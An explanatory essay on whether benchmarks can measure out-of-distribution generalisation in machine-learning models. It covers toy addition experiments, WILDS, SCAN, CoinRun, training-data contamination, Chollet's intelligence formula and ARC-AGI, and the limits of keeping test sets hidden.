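# Can benchmarks measure out-of-distribution generalisation? Hidden tests, contamination and resemblance

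## What "out of distribution" means for a trained model

A developer trains a machine-learning model by adjusting it until it does well on a set of examples, called the training set. Success on unseen examples is called generalisation. Researchers mostly measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. People often take a high benchmark score as evidence that a model can handle tasks unlike the ones it trained on. Whether the score supports that conclusion depends on how the benchmark relates to the training set, and "out of distribution" describes that relation.

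### Three tests for a model that adds

Suppose a developer trains a small model to add two-digit numbers. The numbers from 10 to 99 make 8,100 ordered pairs. The developer trains the model on 6,000 of these pairs, chosen at random, along with their sums, and sets aside the other 2,100.

The 2,100 sums are a held-out set, meaning examples that the developer keeps out of training and uses only for testing. They come from the same distribution as the training sums, so the test is in-distribution. A distribution is the source of the examples, together with the probability of each kind of example. Here the source is any two numbers from 10 to 99, with every pair equally likely. A model that had only stored the 6,000 training answers would fail, so a good score shows that the model has picked up some regularity, but shows much less about which one. If 47 + 38 is in the held-out set, there is about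 a three in four chance that 38 + 47 was in the training set, so a model could do rather well by memorising the training answers and ignoring the order of the numbers.

Next the developer tries three-digit numbers. This test is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a source that differs from the training data in a stated respect, here the length of the numbers. The rule is the same as before, but there is one more column to carry into. If the model gets these sums right because of what it learned on two-digit sums, that is transfer, which means success on a task that comes from something learned on different tasks. If the training set had accidentally included a batch of three-digit sums, the model could get the same score without transfer.

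The next case is addition in base nine, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 15 makes 43 rather than 42. The questions look almost the same as the training sums (only the digit 9 is missing), but the right answers have changed. If no one tells the model about the new rule, 42 is a sensible reply. Researchers have tested real language models on such sums, for instance in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which used bases 8, 9, 11 and 16.

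A little notation keeps these cases apart. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers on generalisation in language processing and sorted their experiments by what differs between training and test. Write x for the question and y for the answer. A distribution then splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The factor p(x) is the probability of each question, and p(y | x) is the probability of each answer to a given question. Hupkes and colleagues call a change in p(x) alone covariate shift, and going to three digits is an example because the rule stays the same. Going to base nine changes p(y | x), which they call label shift. They call a change in both factors a full shift, and base nine is strictly a mild case of that, since numbers containing a 9 disappear from the questions. *Handling Out-of-Distribution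 Data* (2025), a survey, gives an example of a rule change outside arithmetic, in which a word that used to signal a negative opinion becomes slang for something good.

A question can also combine familiar parts in a new way. The developer might remove every training sum in which a 7 stands above an 8 in the units column, then test the model on those sums. The model has seen these digits, sums of this length, and 7 above 8 in the tens column, but never 7 above 8 in the units column.

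### Relative to what, and how far

Three-digit sums are OOD for a model trained only on two-digit sums, until the developer adds three-digit sums to the training set. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) trained addition models on numbers of various maximum lengths and tested them on numbers of up to 100 digits. As the maximum training length increased, less of the test was OOD, even though the test questions stayed the same.

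How far a test case lies from the training data also matters. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former researcher on neural-network models of the brain, argues that the usual division into in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) is too coarse. Its example is a network that recognises forks. If the network is trained on forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork falls between the training examples. If it is trained on forks with three to five tines, a six-tined fork is ordinary in material, shape and lighting but falls outside the training range on one important dimension, the number of tines. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is much further from the training data. In the essay's opinion, most evaluations of AI systems resemble a new fork of a similar design, which is OOD only in a technical sense. In the addition example,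 if a model is trained on two-digit and four-digit sums, three-digit sums fall between the training cases, while 50-digit sums lie far beyond them. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, has proposed an ordered scale of degrees of generalisation.

A claim that a model "generalises out of distribution" is incomplete without a description of the training set, how the test differs from it (in inputs, rule, length or combination of known parts), and roughly by how much.

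Researchers can generate the training data for addition themselves, so they know what it contains. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) trained T5, a language model from Google, on 100,000 sums. Nine in ten of the numbers had 60 digits, because they were drawn at random from all numbers up to that length. The model's accuracy was 1.000 on 10,000 new sums from the same mix, but 0.014 on a test set with a balanced spread of lengths. A second copy of the model, trained on balanced lengths, scored 1.000 on both tests. The first model had failed on *shorter* sums, which a person would find easier, and its perfect in-distribution score gave no sign of this. The paper also found that its models could not do sums longer than those in the training data.

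Later models handled longer numbers much better. The models in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* used a different way of marking each digit's position. They trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and were at least 95% accurate when adding two equally long numbers of up to 120 digits. Patriota (2024), in *Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer*, started from two-digit addition, as in the example above, and reported perfect accuracy on far longer numbers. He designed two kinds of training instance so that the procedure would extend to any length. His result is transfer by the definition above, but it depended partly on his knowing how to add and knowing that the model would be tested on longer numbers.

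Models trained with the same recipe can generalise differently by chance. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) includes sets of ten training runs in which the training error fell to nearly zero every time, but the runs performed very differently on numbers of 20 to 100 digits.

### Splits with known training data: WILDS and SCAN

Before large language models became dominant, researchers usually studied out-of-distribution generalisation with access to the whole training set. They chose how the test data should differ from the training data and split the dataset accordingly.

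*Wilds* (2020) did this for ten datasets from practical applications. Each example is labelled with its domain, such as the hospital, camera or country it came from, and in the simplest kind of split the training and test domains do not overlap. In the Camelyon17 dataset, a model classifies small patches of microscope slides of lymph-node tissue by whether they contain tumour. The slides come from five hospitals. The model trains on slides from some of them, and the OOD test uses slides from a different hospital, where laboratories stain and scan the tissue a little differently. Average accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from the new hospital. Random guessing would score 50%, because half the patches contain tumour.

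Some of such a drop may occur because the new hospital's slides are harder to read, not because of the shift. WILDS discusses this problem using a dataset of photographs in which models must find heads of wheat. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder for any model, whatever its training. WILDS therefore keeps the test images fixed and varies the training set. A model trained with some images from the test regions scored 63.3%, and a model trained without them scored 49.6%. Because both were tested on the same images, the 13.7-point difference is due to the shift. The Camelyon17 comparison lacks this control, so its 22.9-point drop may include some difference in difficulty.

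WILDS states that it looked for datasets with large performance drops and left out real-world shifts that made little difference. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that a change of hospital or country can hurt a model badly, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

SCAN came from a different tradition, the long argument over whether neural networks can recombine what they know as people do. Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced it in *Generalization without Systematicity*. It is an artificial language with 13 words and 20,910 commands, such as "jump left" or "walk around right twice", and each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. They trained recurrent neural networks (a type that reads its input one word at a time) on part of the language and tested them on the rest, holding out a different part in each experiment.

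| What the test contained | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on at most 22 | 20.8% |
| Compound commands with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Compound commands with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

On the random split, one network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the others right. Lake and Baroni explain that even a training set half that size contained every simple component of the test commands, several times each on average.

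The last two rows of the table show very different results from similar experiments. In both cases the networks saw the target command only by itself, and saw other verbs in every kind of compound. But the *action* of turning left also occurs in the answers to "walk left", "jump left" and many other commands, so the networks had plenty of practice at producing it in context. The action of jumping occurred only in the answer to "jump" itself. Holding out the compound "turn left" commands therefore left most of the relevant experience in the training set. When Lake and Baroni added compound "jump" commands to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3% after eight were added, 77.8% after 16 and 88.4% after 32. Somebody who saw only the last figure might well have concluded that the network had learned how "twice" and "around" apply to any verb.

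*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Loula and colleagues then proposed fairer splits, made only of familiar words in new arrangements, and reached the same negative conclusion. Convolutional networks, which have a different design, later did better, but their errors followed no rule. These results all come from small networks of the late 2010s and do not describe present systems. The method has lasted, along with the warning that two splits of the same data can produce scores of 99.8% and 1.2%.

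### When the two scores rise together

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that in-distribution accuracy often predicts OOD accuracy. The researchers tested more than 3,000 trained models, mainly image classifiers, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on fresh data from its training distribution and on data from a shifted one, then plotted the two against each other. On a suitably stretched scale, the points fell close to a straight line. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and a second test set that other researchers had collected by nearly the same procedure, the fit had an R² of 0.997 over 1,060 models (1 would be a perfect line). For satellite images from later years, it was 0.984. OOD accuracy was usually lower than in-distribution accuracy, but by a predictable amount, and models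 with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this might happen. Take two classes of points with centres at +μ and −μ in a space of d dimensions, and noise of size σ around each. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let a shift move the centre μ to αμ + βΔ, with Δ a random direction, and scale the noise from σ to γσ. The accuracy becomes Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / γσ‖θ‖). In a space of many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to θ, so the term with Δ almost vanishes, and what remains is

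Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before it),

which is a straight line on the stretched scale. The argument needs θ to be independent of Δ. If a model has had extra training data that contains information about the shift, that independence fails, and the model can land above the line.

The trend had exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on the new one, so the in-distribution score was almost useless for predicting accuracy there. Adding plain random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures lowered R² to 0.44, but noise with the same statistical structure as the pictures restored it to 0.93. A wildlife-photo dataset lost its regular trend under a different in-distribution split. No theory could yet predict which shifts would follow the trend. Researchers have to measure it for each shift, which requires knowing what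 the models were trained on.

Nearly all the models in the study were trained on one known dataset. For models that had first been trained on a broader collection of images, Miller and colleagues kept the label "in-distribution" but conceded that the additional data "alters the meaning of the term".

### What changes with language models

Broad training can turn an OOD test into an in-distribution one without anyone noticing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and captions from the web, did very well on sketches and paintings, which had been a hard OOD test for earlier models trained on photographs. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether CLIP had generalised or had simply seen many sketches. They trained one CLIP model on 57 million photographs, with drawings and paintings filtered out, and another on an equally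 large random sample of web images. The two scored about the same on photographs (39.7% and 37.0%), but on drawings and paintings the photographs-only model scored 17.8%, against 39.6% for the other. Some transfer did occur, since 17.8% is far above guessing among hundreds of categories, but more than half of the apparent ability depended on training examples of the kind the test was supposed to hold out.

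An earlier study had looked for contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. It removed near-duplicates of the test pictures from the training data and found that CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found at least 11 million drawings and paintings still in that cleaned dataset, so removing the copies had not made the test OOD.

The same questions arise about text for language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had no special training in arithmetic. It did arithmetic by in-context learning, which means performing a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Given a few worked examples, it got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.4% of three-digit ones, 25.5% of four-digit ones and 9.3% of five-digit ones, according to the table in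 *a survey on GPT-3* (2022).

It is hard to tell which of those tests were OOD, because nobody set a maximum length for the sums in the training text, whereas the developer of the small adding model did. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for their three-digit problems in two written forms, with a plus sign and with the word "plus". Such a search can find copies, but it misses the same sum in a table, on a receipt or in a differently worded exercise, and it does not count how many *other* three-digit sums the model had read. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that accuracy on arithmetic correlates highly with how often the particular numbers occur in text, which suggests that models succeed partly because they have seen those numbers before. The survey also attributes part of the trouble with long numbers to the software that cuts text into pieces for the model,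 because it splits long numbers in unpredictable places.

By 2025 this difficulty had disappeared, at least for easy sums. Four openly available models in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition without any fine-tuning for arithmetic. The scores don't show whether these models had learned a more general procedure than GPT-3, had seen more sums in training, or both.

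Checking whether a test is out of distribution for a model requires looking at its training data, which outsiders can't do for most leading models. Hupkes and colleagues noted in 2022 that developers often did not publish the data behind large models, so nobody could tell whether supposedly new test words were new to the model. Their classification scheme uses "assumed shift" for experiments in which the difference between training and test data is only assumed. Publishing the data would only partly solve the problem, because a corpus drawn from much of the web contains a little of nearly everything. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data for such models as blurry.

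Researchers have found ways around this, but they have drawbacks. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a language model from scratch on simple machine-written stories with practically no spelling mistakes, then added misspellings to the test. We know exactly how this test is OOD, but the model is a toy. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that read both images and text, estimated that for at least 90% of open models, the training data overlapped in content by no more than 5% with pictures chosen to be unusual. It used this estimate as a starting point for judging closed models too. That is reasonable if closed models are trained on roughly the same data as open ones, but outsiders can't check this.

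After training a model on web text, developers train it further on tasks built to make it better at coding, research and other work. Companies pay large sums for such training environments. A kind of problem that is rare on the web may therefore be common in this later stage. Base-nine addition, for example, is rare in ordinary writing, but a developer who wanted a model to be good at it could generate a million examples in an afternoon.

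The system under test now usually includes a harness as well as a model. The harness is the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and may use during the test. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as the model plus its harness. If the harness for the adding model includes a calculator, a perfect score on 50-digit sums can't show whether the model learned to carry.

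Even if a company published everything, including its training tasks, someone would still have to judge how far a given test is from all of it. The number of digits is an obvious measure for sums, though the T5 experiment showed that fewer digits can be as unfamiliar to a model as more. There is no agreed way to measure how similar a legal brief is to a contract summary, or one puzzle game to another. Hupkes and colleagues found no precise definition even of a "domain" of text, and no common standard for evaluating generalisation. Two researchers given the same training tasks and the same test can disagree about whether the test is out of distribution without either being mistaken.

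## The argument for testing generalisation apart from any one task

A developer who knows that a test will consist of two-digit sums can easily write the rule for carrying into a program or train a model on all 8,100 sums. Either system will get full marks, but that result is no reason to expect it to do well in base nine, let alone at a card game.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, built an argument about AI testing on this observation. It has three premises and a conclusion:

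1. Developers can buy skill at a known task, with built-in knowledge or with unlimited practice.
2. Skill bought in this way is poor evidence of how a system will handle a new task.
3. Developers cannot prepare a system for tasks they do not know.
4. So anyone who wants to measure generalisation should use unfamiliar tasks, hide them from developers, and take into account the knowledge and practice that each system brings to the test.

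### Buying skill

Chollet calls built-in knowledge "priors" and what a system picks up from data "experience". Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied almost entirely on priors, because its engineers had built in its knowledge of chess. At the other extreme, a lookup table of questions and answers starts out empty and relies on experience. With enough entries, it can do well at any fixed task without containing any general rules. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's benchmarks, warns that skill gained in either way masks a system's own ability to generalise.

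Chollet's example of skill gained through heavy practice is OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and could beat top human players. Within days of its opening to the public, players who were far from champions found ways to beat it reliably. It also handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Skill at a task can mislead people about machines because it is fairly good evidence of how well other people learn. People aren't born knowing chess and can't practise it for 45,000 years, so a strong human player must be good at learning. The same inference fails for a machine, because its skill at chess may come from its engineers.

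*Accuracy on the Line* seems to count against the second premise, because it found a steady link between scores on familiar data and scores on shifted data. But nobody in that study had raised scores by practising on the test images. When developers can do that, two systems can swap ranks, as happened in experiments with video games.

### Agents tested on the levels they had practised

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error, rewarding it when it succeeds. Researchers used to test an agent on the same game levels it had trained on. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, a post announcing a new game called CoinRun, compared this practice to testing on the training set in other kinds of machine learning.

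*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) describes the game. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. Obstacles, some of them moving, kill it on contact. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin, and each level lasts at most 1,000 steps. A program generates each level from a number, so there are billions of possible levels, and the researchers know exactly which ones an agent has trained on.

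The researchers trained nine agents for the same total time. Eight replayed a fixed set of levels, with sets ranging from 100 to 16,000 levels. The ninth played a new level each time, about two million in all. The researchers then tested all nine on unseen levels, with no further training, and repeated the whole experiment five times. They also tried a deeper neural network.

| Levels in training set | Training levels solved | New levels solved | New levels solved, deeper network |
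|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.3% |

Of the nine agents, the one trained on 100 levels did best on the levels it had practised and worst on new ones, so the old way of testing would have ranked it first. The last column shows that a better network made no difference with 100 training levels but a large difference with 4,000. A benchmark with too little variety in training could therefore also have hidden a real improvement in design.

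The size of the gap depends on the game. In a maze game, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92.1% of those and 68.1% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 training mazes. A follow-up, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), trained agents on 500 levels in each of a set of games and found a lot of overfitting (learning details of the training levels that do not carry over to new ones) in most of them. In some games the gap was small only because the agents played badly on both sets, so a small gap does not by itself show that agents generalise well.

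Chollet welcomed tests like CoinRun but thought they measured only the mildest form of generalisation. CoinRun's training and test levels come from the same generator, so the test is in-distribution. Its designers also built the game so that existing methods could learn to play it almost perfectly, given enough training levels.

### New to the system, or new to its makers as well

Chollet's scale starts at zero, with programs that face nothing new. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation doesn't generalise, however well it plays. Above that he distinguishes three degrees:

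- **Local generalisation** is success on new examples from a known distribution, after dense practice on that distribution. CoinRun belongs here, and so do the held-out two-digit sums.
- **Broad generalisation** is the ability to handle a wide category of related tasks without further human help, including situations that the makers could not have foreseen. One of Chollet's examples is a household robot that can enter a strange kitchen and make a cup of coffee.
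- **Extreme generalisation** is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. In 2019 Chollet knew of no examples except humans and possibly some other animals.

A separate distinction is between system-centric generalisation, which is success in situations new to the system, and developer-aware generalisation, which is success in situations new to both the system and its developers. Developers can build their knowledge into a system without putting it in the training data, by choosing the architecture, the format of the examples or the order of practice. The success of Patriota's small addition model was system-centric but not developer-aware, because he had planned its training with longer sums in mind. Chollet notes that the two notions coincide if one counts the developer as part of the system.

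The third premise depends on the distinction between keeping test items from the model, which a random split can do, and keeping them from its developers, which requires a hidden test.

### A formula for efficient learning

Hiding the tasks is only half of Chollet's conclusion. The other half is to take priors and experience into account, and for that he proposed a formula. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. For systems that reach a required level of skill on each task, it can be written as

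I = average over tasks T of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

where the sum Σ runs over curricula C.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | The system's intelligence over a chosen scope of tasks |
| T | One task in that scope |
| θ | The level of skill required on T |
| ω | A weight that puts skill at different tasks on a common scale of value |
| C | A curriculum, meaning one course of training that brings the system to the required skill |
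| p(C) | The probability of that curriculum |
| GD | Generalisation difficulty: the share of the solution that the system must work out for itself |
| P | Priors: the share of the solution that is built in before training |
| E | Experience: the share of the solution that the training data supplies |

The three shares are amounts of information. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the required skill, and H(S) its length. Write H(S | K) for the length that remains to be written when K is already given. If A₀ is the untrained system, Aₜ the system at step t of training, dₜ the data it receives at that step, and S′ the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, then

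P = [H(S) − H(S | A₀)] / H(S)

E = Σₜ [H(S | Aₜ) − H(S | Aₜ, dₜ)] / H(S)

GD = H(S | S′, A₀) / H(S)

Only information relevant to the task counts, so a system that adds numbers loses nothing by also knowing French poetry.

The formula gives less credit for skill that comes from built-in knowledge or training data, as an invented example shows. Suppose the solution is 100 bits long and three systems all reach the required skill. The first has 10 bits built in, gets 30 from its training data and works out the other 60, so its ratio GD / (P + E) is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The second also has 10 bits built in but gets 70 from data and works out only 20, so its ratio is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The third has 70 built in and gets 10 from data, so its ratio is also 0.25. An ordinary benchmark would rank the three equal. If a developer trains a model on every sum that can appear in the test, whatever worked in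 training also works in the test, so GD is zero and the task adds nothing to the total.

Nobody can calculate I for a real system, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. The formula also ignores computation, time and energy, which Chollet mentions as alternatives but sets aside. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that systems with similar accuracy on his benchmarks differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000, and presents this as confirmation of his framework. This confirms it only loosely, because the survey compares the cost of running systems, while the formula concerns the knowledge and data that went into them.

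### How ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 apply the argument

Chollet's paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a benchmark now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

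Here is an invented task in that format, with digits for colours and dots for empty cells:

```
First pair            Second pair           Test input

2 . .     . . .       . 4 .     . . .       . 6 .
. . 3  →  . . .       . . .  →  . . .       . 1 .  →  ?
. . .     2 . 3       5 . .     5 4 .       7 . .
```

Perhaps the simplest rule that fits both pairs is to copy each column's colour into the bottom row, but this rule can't place both colours in the middle column of the test input. A person will probably see the coloured cells as things that fall. The 6 then lands on top of the 1, so the answer has 7 and 1 in the bottom row and 6 above the 1. Neither pair shows one cell resting on another, so the solver has to supply the idea that two solid objects can't occupy the same place. Supplying that idea is a small example of what GD measures.

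The format applies each part of the argument. Test-takers get only a few examples of each rule, which limits their experience with it. To control priors, Chollet restricted the tasks to what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the basic ideas that children have very early: objects that persist and collide, agents with goals, small numbers and simple arithmetic, and elementary geometry and topology. The tasks require no language or facts about the world. To keep developers from preparing, he made every task different and held some back. The original release had 400 public training tasks and 400 public evaluation tasks, with 100 private ones for competitions.

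The first competition, in 2020, cast doubt on the premise that developers can't prepare for unknown tasks. The winning entry scored 20% on the private tasks, but according to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, the entries together solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search. A brute-force program tries huge numbers of combinations of simple operations until one reproduces the example pairs. The developers had not seen the private tasks, but they had guessed well enough which operations would make up the rules. The programs' skill also came partly from computing power, which the formula does not include.

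ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It keeps the grids but is designed to make such preparation less useful. Its tasks combine several rules, or apply one rule in steps that each depend on the result of the last. In one task, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into a hole of the same shape. Reviewers compared the tasks and removed overlaps where they judged that a single program could solve two of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on a later interactive version, says that people need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 task, although the ARC-AGI-2 paper gave an average of 2.7 minutes for the latter.

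In May 2025 the brute-force program that won the 2020 competition scored 17.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fell from 53.0% to 3.0%, so the new tasks were much harder for both systems, and the program's drop does not show that the new design defeats brute force in particular. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that by the end of the year Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2 in a purpose-built harness. They also suspect that models had by then overfitted to both versions.

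### No test is free of tasks

No benchmark can fully test generalisation apart from particular tasks. Even a hidden test is a list of tasks, and doing well on it shows skill at those. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on competing definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), objects that ARC in particular may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, concedes much of this in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*. He says each task teaches a mini skill and then tests it, so the benchmark shows that a system can learn within a narrow domain, and he does not claim that it measures AGI.

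The best reply is that the tasks are a sample, like the people questioned in an opinion poll, and a sample can support conclusions about the larger group it came from. Success on 100 unseen ARC tasks is good evidence about the next 100 from the same source. A score on practised tasks cannot provide that evidence. Psychologists do something similar when they estimate a broad ability from several different tests.

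But the reply holds only for the population that the sample represents. If every task is a grid puzzle, only evidence that puzzle scores predict success elsewhere can justify extending the conclusion to work on contracts or in kitchens. Chollet listed the lack of such evidence among ARC's weaknesses in 2019. He also admitted that he had no measure of how much the evaluation tasks differed from the training tasks, and that some of the tasks, about 1,000 in all, probably overlapped in concept.

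A proposal posted on a forum in 2026 deals with the difficulty by changing how developers choose the test. Usually the training data, the validation data (for adjusting the settings) and the test data all come from one distribution, which is fine when the job is to process more data of the same kind. But suppose the job is to describe what a program will do when it runs, given its code. The developer could train on Python and C++, validate on those two plus Lisp, and test only on Java. Java is out-of-distribution for the model but still within the job as the developer understands it. A good score on Java is evidence that the model has learned to read programs, whereas a model that had learned only a certain style of Python could still score well on more Python.

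Such a test quickly loses its value when it is reused. If the developers look at the Java score, change the model and try again, Java becomes another validation set that they end up fitting the model to. The proposal is therefore to keep several distinct OOD test sets in reserve and use each one sparingly, ideally once.

This is sound advice, but following it takes a lot of work. The sets have to differ from one another as well as from the training data, since otherwise using one reveals what the others test. Good sets also take time to make. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in late 2021, more than three years before its release, and meanwhile the competitions kept using the same 100 private tasks from ARC-AGI-1. Someone also has to decide what the model's job includes. If the developer only wanted a model for Python, failure on Java would be irrelevant.

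### Whose prior knowledge counts

ARC's designers chose to allow the prior knowledge that humans have. Someone who looks at the falling-cells task sees shapes in space, helped by a visual system that evolved to do this. A language model usually gets the same task as rows of numbers. It may fail because it doesn't readily detect a column in them, and its score would then reflect a missing prior rather than poor learning.

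Chollet answers that no choice of starting knowledge is neutral. Every task requires some, so a test's designer can only choose whether to state what it assumes. A fair comparison between machines and people must assume only knowledge that both can have, and people can't discard the ideas about objects and numbers that they grew up with. The list of assumed knowledge is public, so developers can build those ideas into their systems, using the public training tasks to help. Chollet accepts that ARC therefore measures a *human-like* form of intelligence. He also acknowledges that science may not yet understand Core Knowledge well, and that his tasks may not capture it properly.

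The human trials for ARC-AGI-2 provide some evidence that specialised knowledge doesn't help much with its tasks. Each evaluation task was solvable by at least two members of the public, and occupation, mathematical background and programming experience had no clear relation to success among the 407 participants. But trials with only human participants can't show whether the tasks are fair to a system without human vision.

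A fixed list of permitted priors also doesn't show how much a given system knows beyond the list. CompressARC, which Liao and Gu entered for ARC Prize 2025, is a tiny network with 76,000 parameters that starts from random settings on each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, so it has almost no experience. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. The brute-force winner of 2020 also scored 20%, on the private tasks, using a stock of operations that its developer had prepared with ARC in mind. The formula would rate the two systems very differently if anyone could compute it, but their scores are the same, so we can only tell them apart by knowing how their developers built them.

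### No learner does well on everything

The No Free Lunch theorems, a family of results in the mathematics of learning, seem to rule out general ability. Suppose a learner has seen the answers to some yes-or-no questions and must answer a new one. Of all the possible rules that fit the answers so far, half give "yes" and half give "no". Averaged over all those rules, every learner is right half the time, the same as guessing at random.

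The average gives equal weight to every conceivable rule, and under nearly all of them past cases don't help predict new ones. As Chollet points out, the real world is much more orderly, and a learner suited to that order can do well on a great many real tasks. He accepts, however, that even human intelligence is specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

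That is why his formula averages over a stated scope. "General" means general over that scope, and whoever picks the tasks and their weights influences which system ranks highest. The theorems allow generalisation to be measured, but they rule out a single number that holds for every purpose.

### When training covers nearly everything

A developer might accept all of this and still doubt that it matters. If the training data contains nearly every kind of task that customers want done, the system seldom meets a new one, and customers have little reason to care how well it learns from scratch. Training a system on thousands of tasks may be less elegant than building one that learns quickly, but it still produces a system that can do what customers want.

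Chollet and colleagues concede much of this in their 2026 report. They think reasoning models can already automate a field reliably, with no new science, if the training data covers the necessary knowledge and answers can be checked automatically. They give competition mathematics and programming as examples.

They reply that meeting those conditions takes specialised and expensive work, because someone has to collect the knowledge and build the checks for each field. Developers will do this only where the return justifies it, which will leave out many jobs. Other jobs have no reliable check, and new ones appear whenever a law, a product or a machine changes. A system that needed fewer examples would be cheaper to bring into all of these.

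The strength of this reply depends on how much useful work lies outside the covered fields. That share shrinks as developers train systems on more fields, and it differs between buyers. An office that sorts the same customs forms every day should test a system on those forms, and a hidden puzzle benchmark would add little. If the rules for the forms change every month, the office mainly needs to find out how the system copes with unfamiliar rules.

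## What hiding a test set protects and what it does not

Chollet's argument requires hidden benchmarks, held-out test sets whose items the developers of the tested systems cannot see. Secrecy is never complete, because a test is useful only if someone runs systems on it and reports the results, and both steps reveal something about the items.

### Public, semi-private and private tasks

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* sets out three levels of secrecy. ARC Prize publishes some of its tasks for practice. It doesn't publish its semi-private set, but it sends those tasks to companies' models through their interfaces, so some leakage is possible. It shows its fully private set only to a few trusted parties and uses it to rank entries in its competition.

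| Grade | Who receives the items | Main ways that information escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Copies on the web get into training data |
| Semi-private | The keeper, and any company whose model takes the test | The company's servers receive every question |
| Fully private | The keeper and a few trusted parties | Insiders pass items on, or reported scores reveal something about the answers |

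Publishing a test set is the simplest way for its tasks and answers to get into training data. People copy them onto other websites, and developers collect the copies along with the rest of the web. Training on these copies can raise a model's score without making it more capable.

Queries to a company's model are harder to avoid. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, compare AI testing with the SAT, the American college-entrance exam. Students remember only some of the SAT's confidential questions afterwards. A model has to receive each question in full to answer it, so the company running the model gets a complete copy of the test and may store it. The copy has no answer key, but the company could ask experts or other models to work out the answers.

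ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to retain its tasks. It leaves web search off during tests, because a search could put a task on the open web. It still expects limited leakage over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It also tests commercial models only from companies whose interfaces earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that a business with many customers needs models that generalise. This revenue rule may discourage a company from building a model that does well only on ARC. But a high score also helps to sell a model, and outsiders can't check whether a company deleted the tasks.

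A tester can avoid the problem by running the system on a computer the tester controls. Competition entrants accept this, but companies seldom hand over closed models, so a semi-private test is usually the most secret test that can be run on the leading models.

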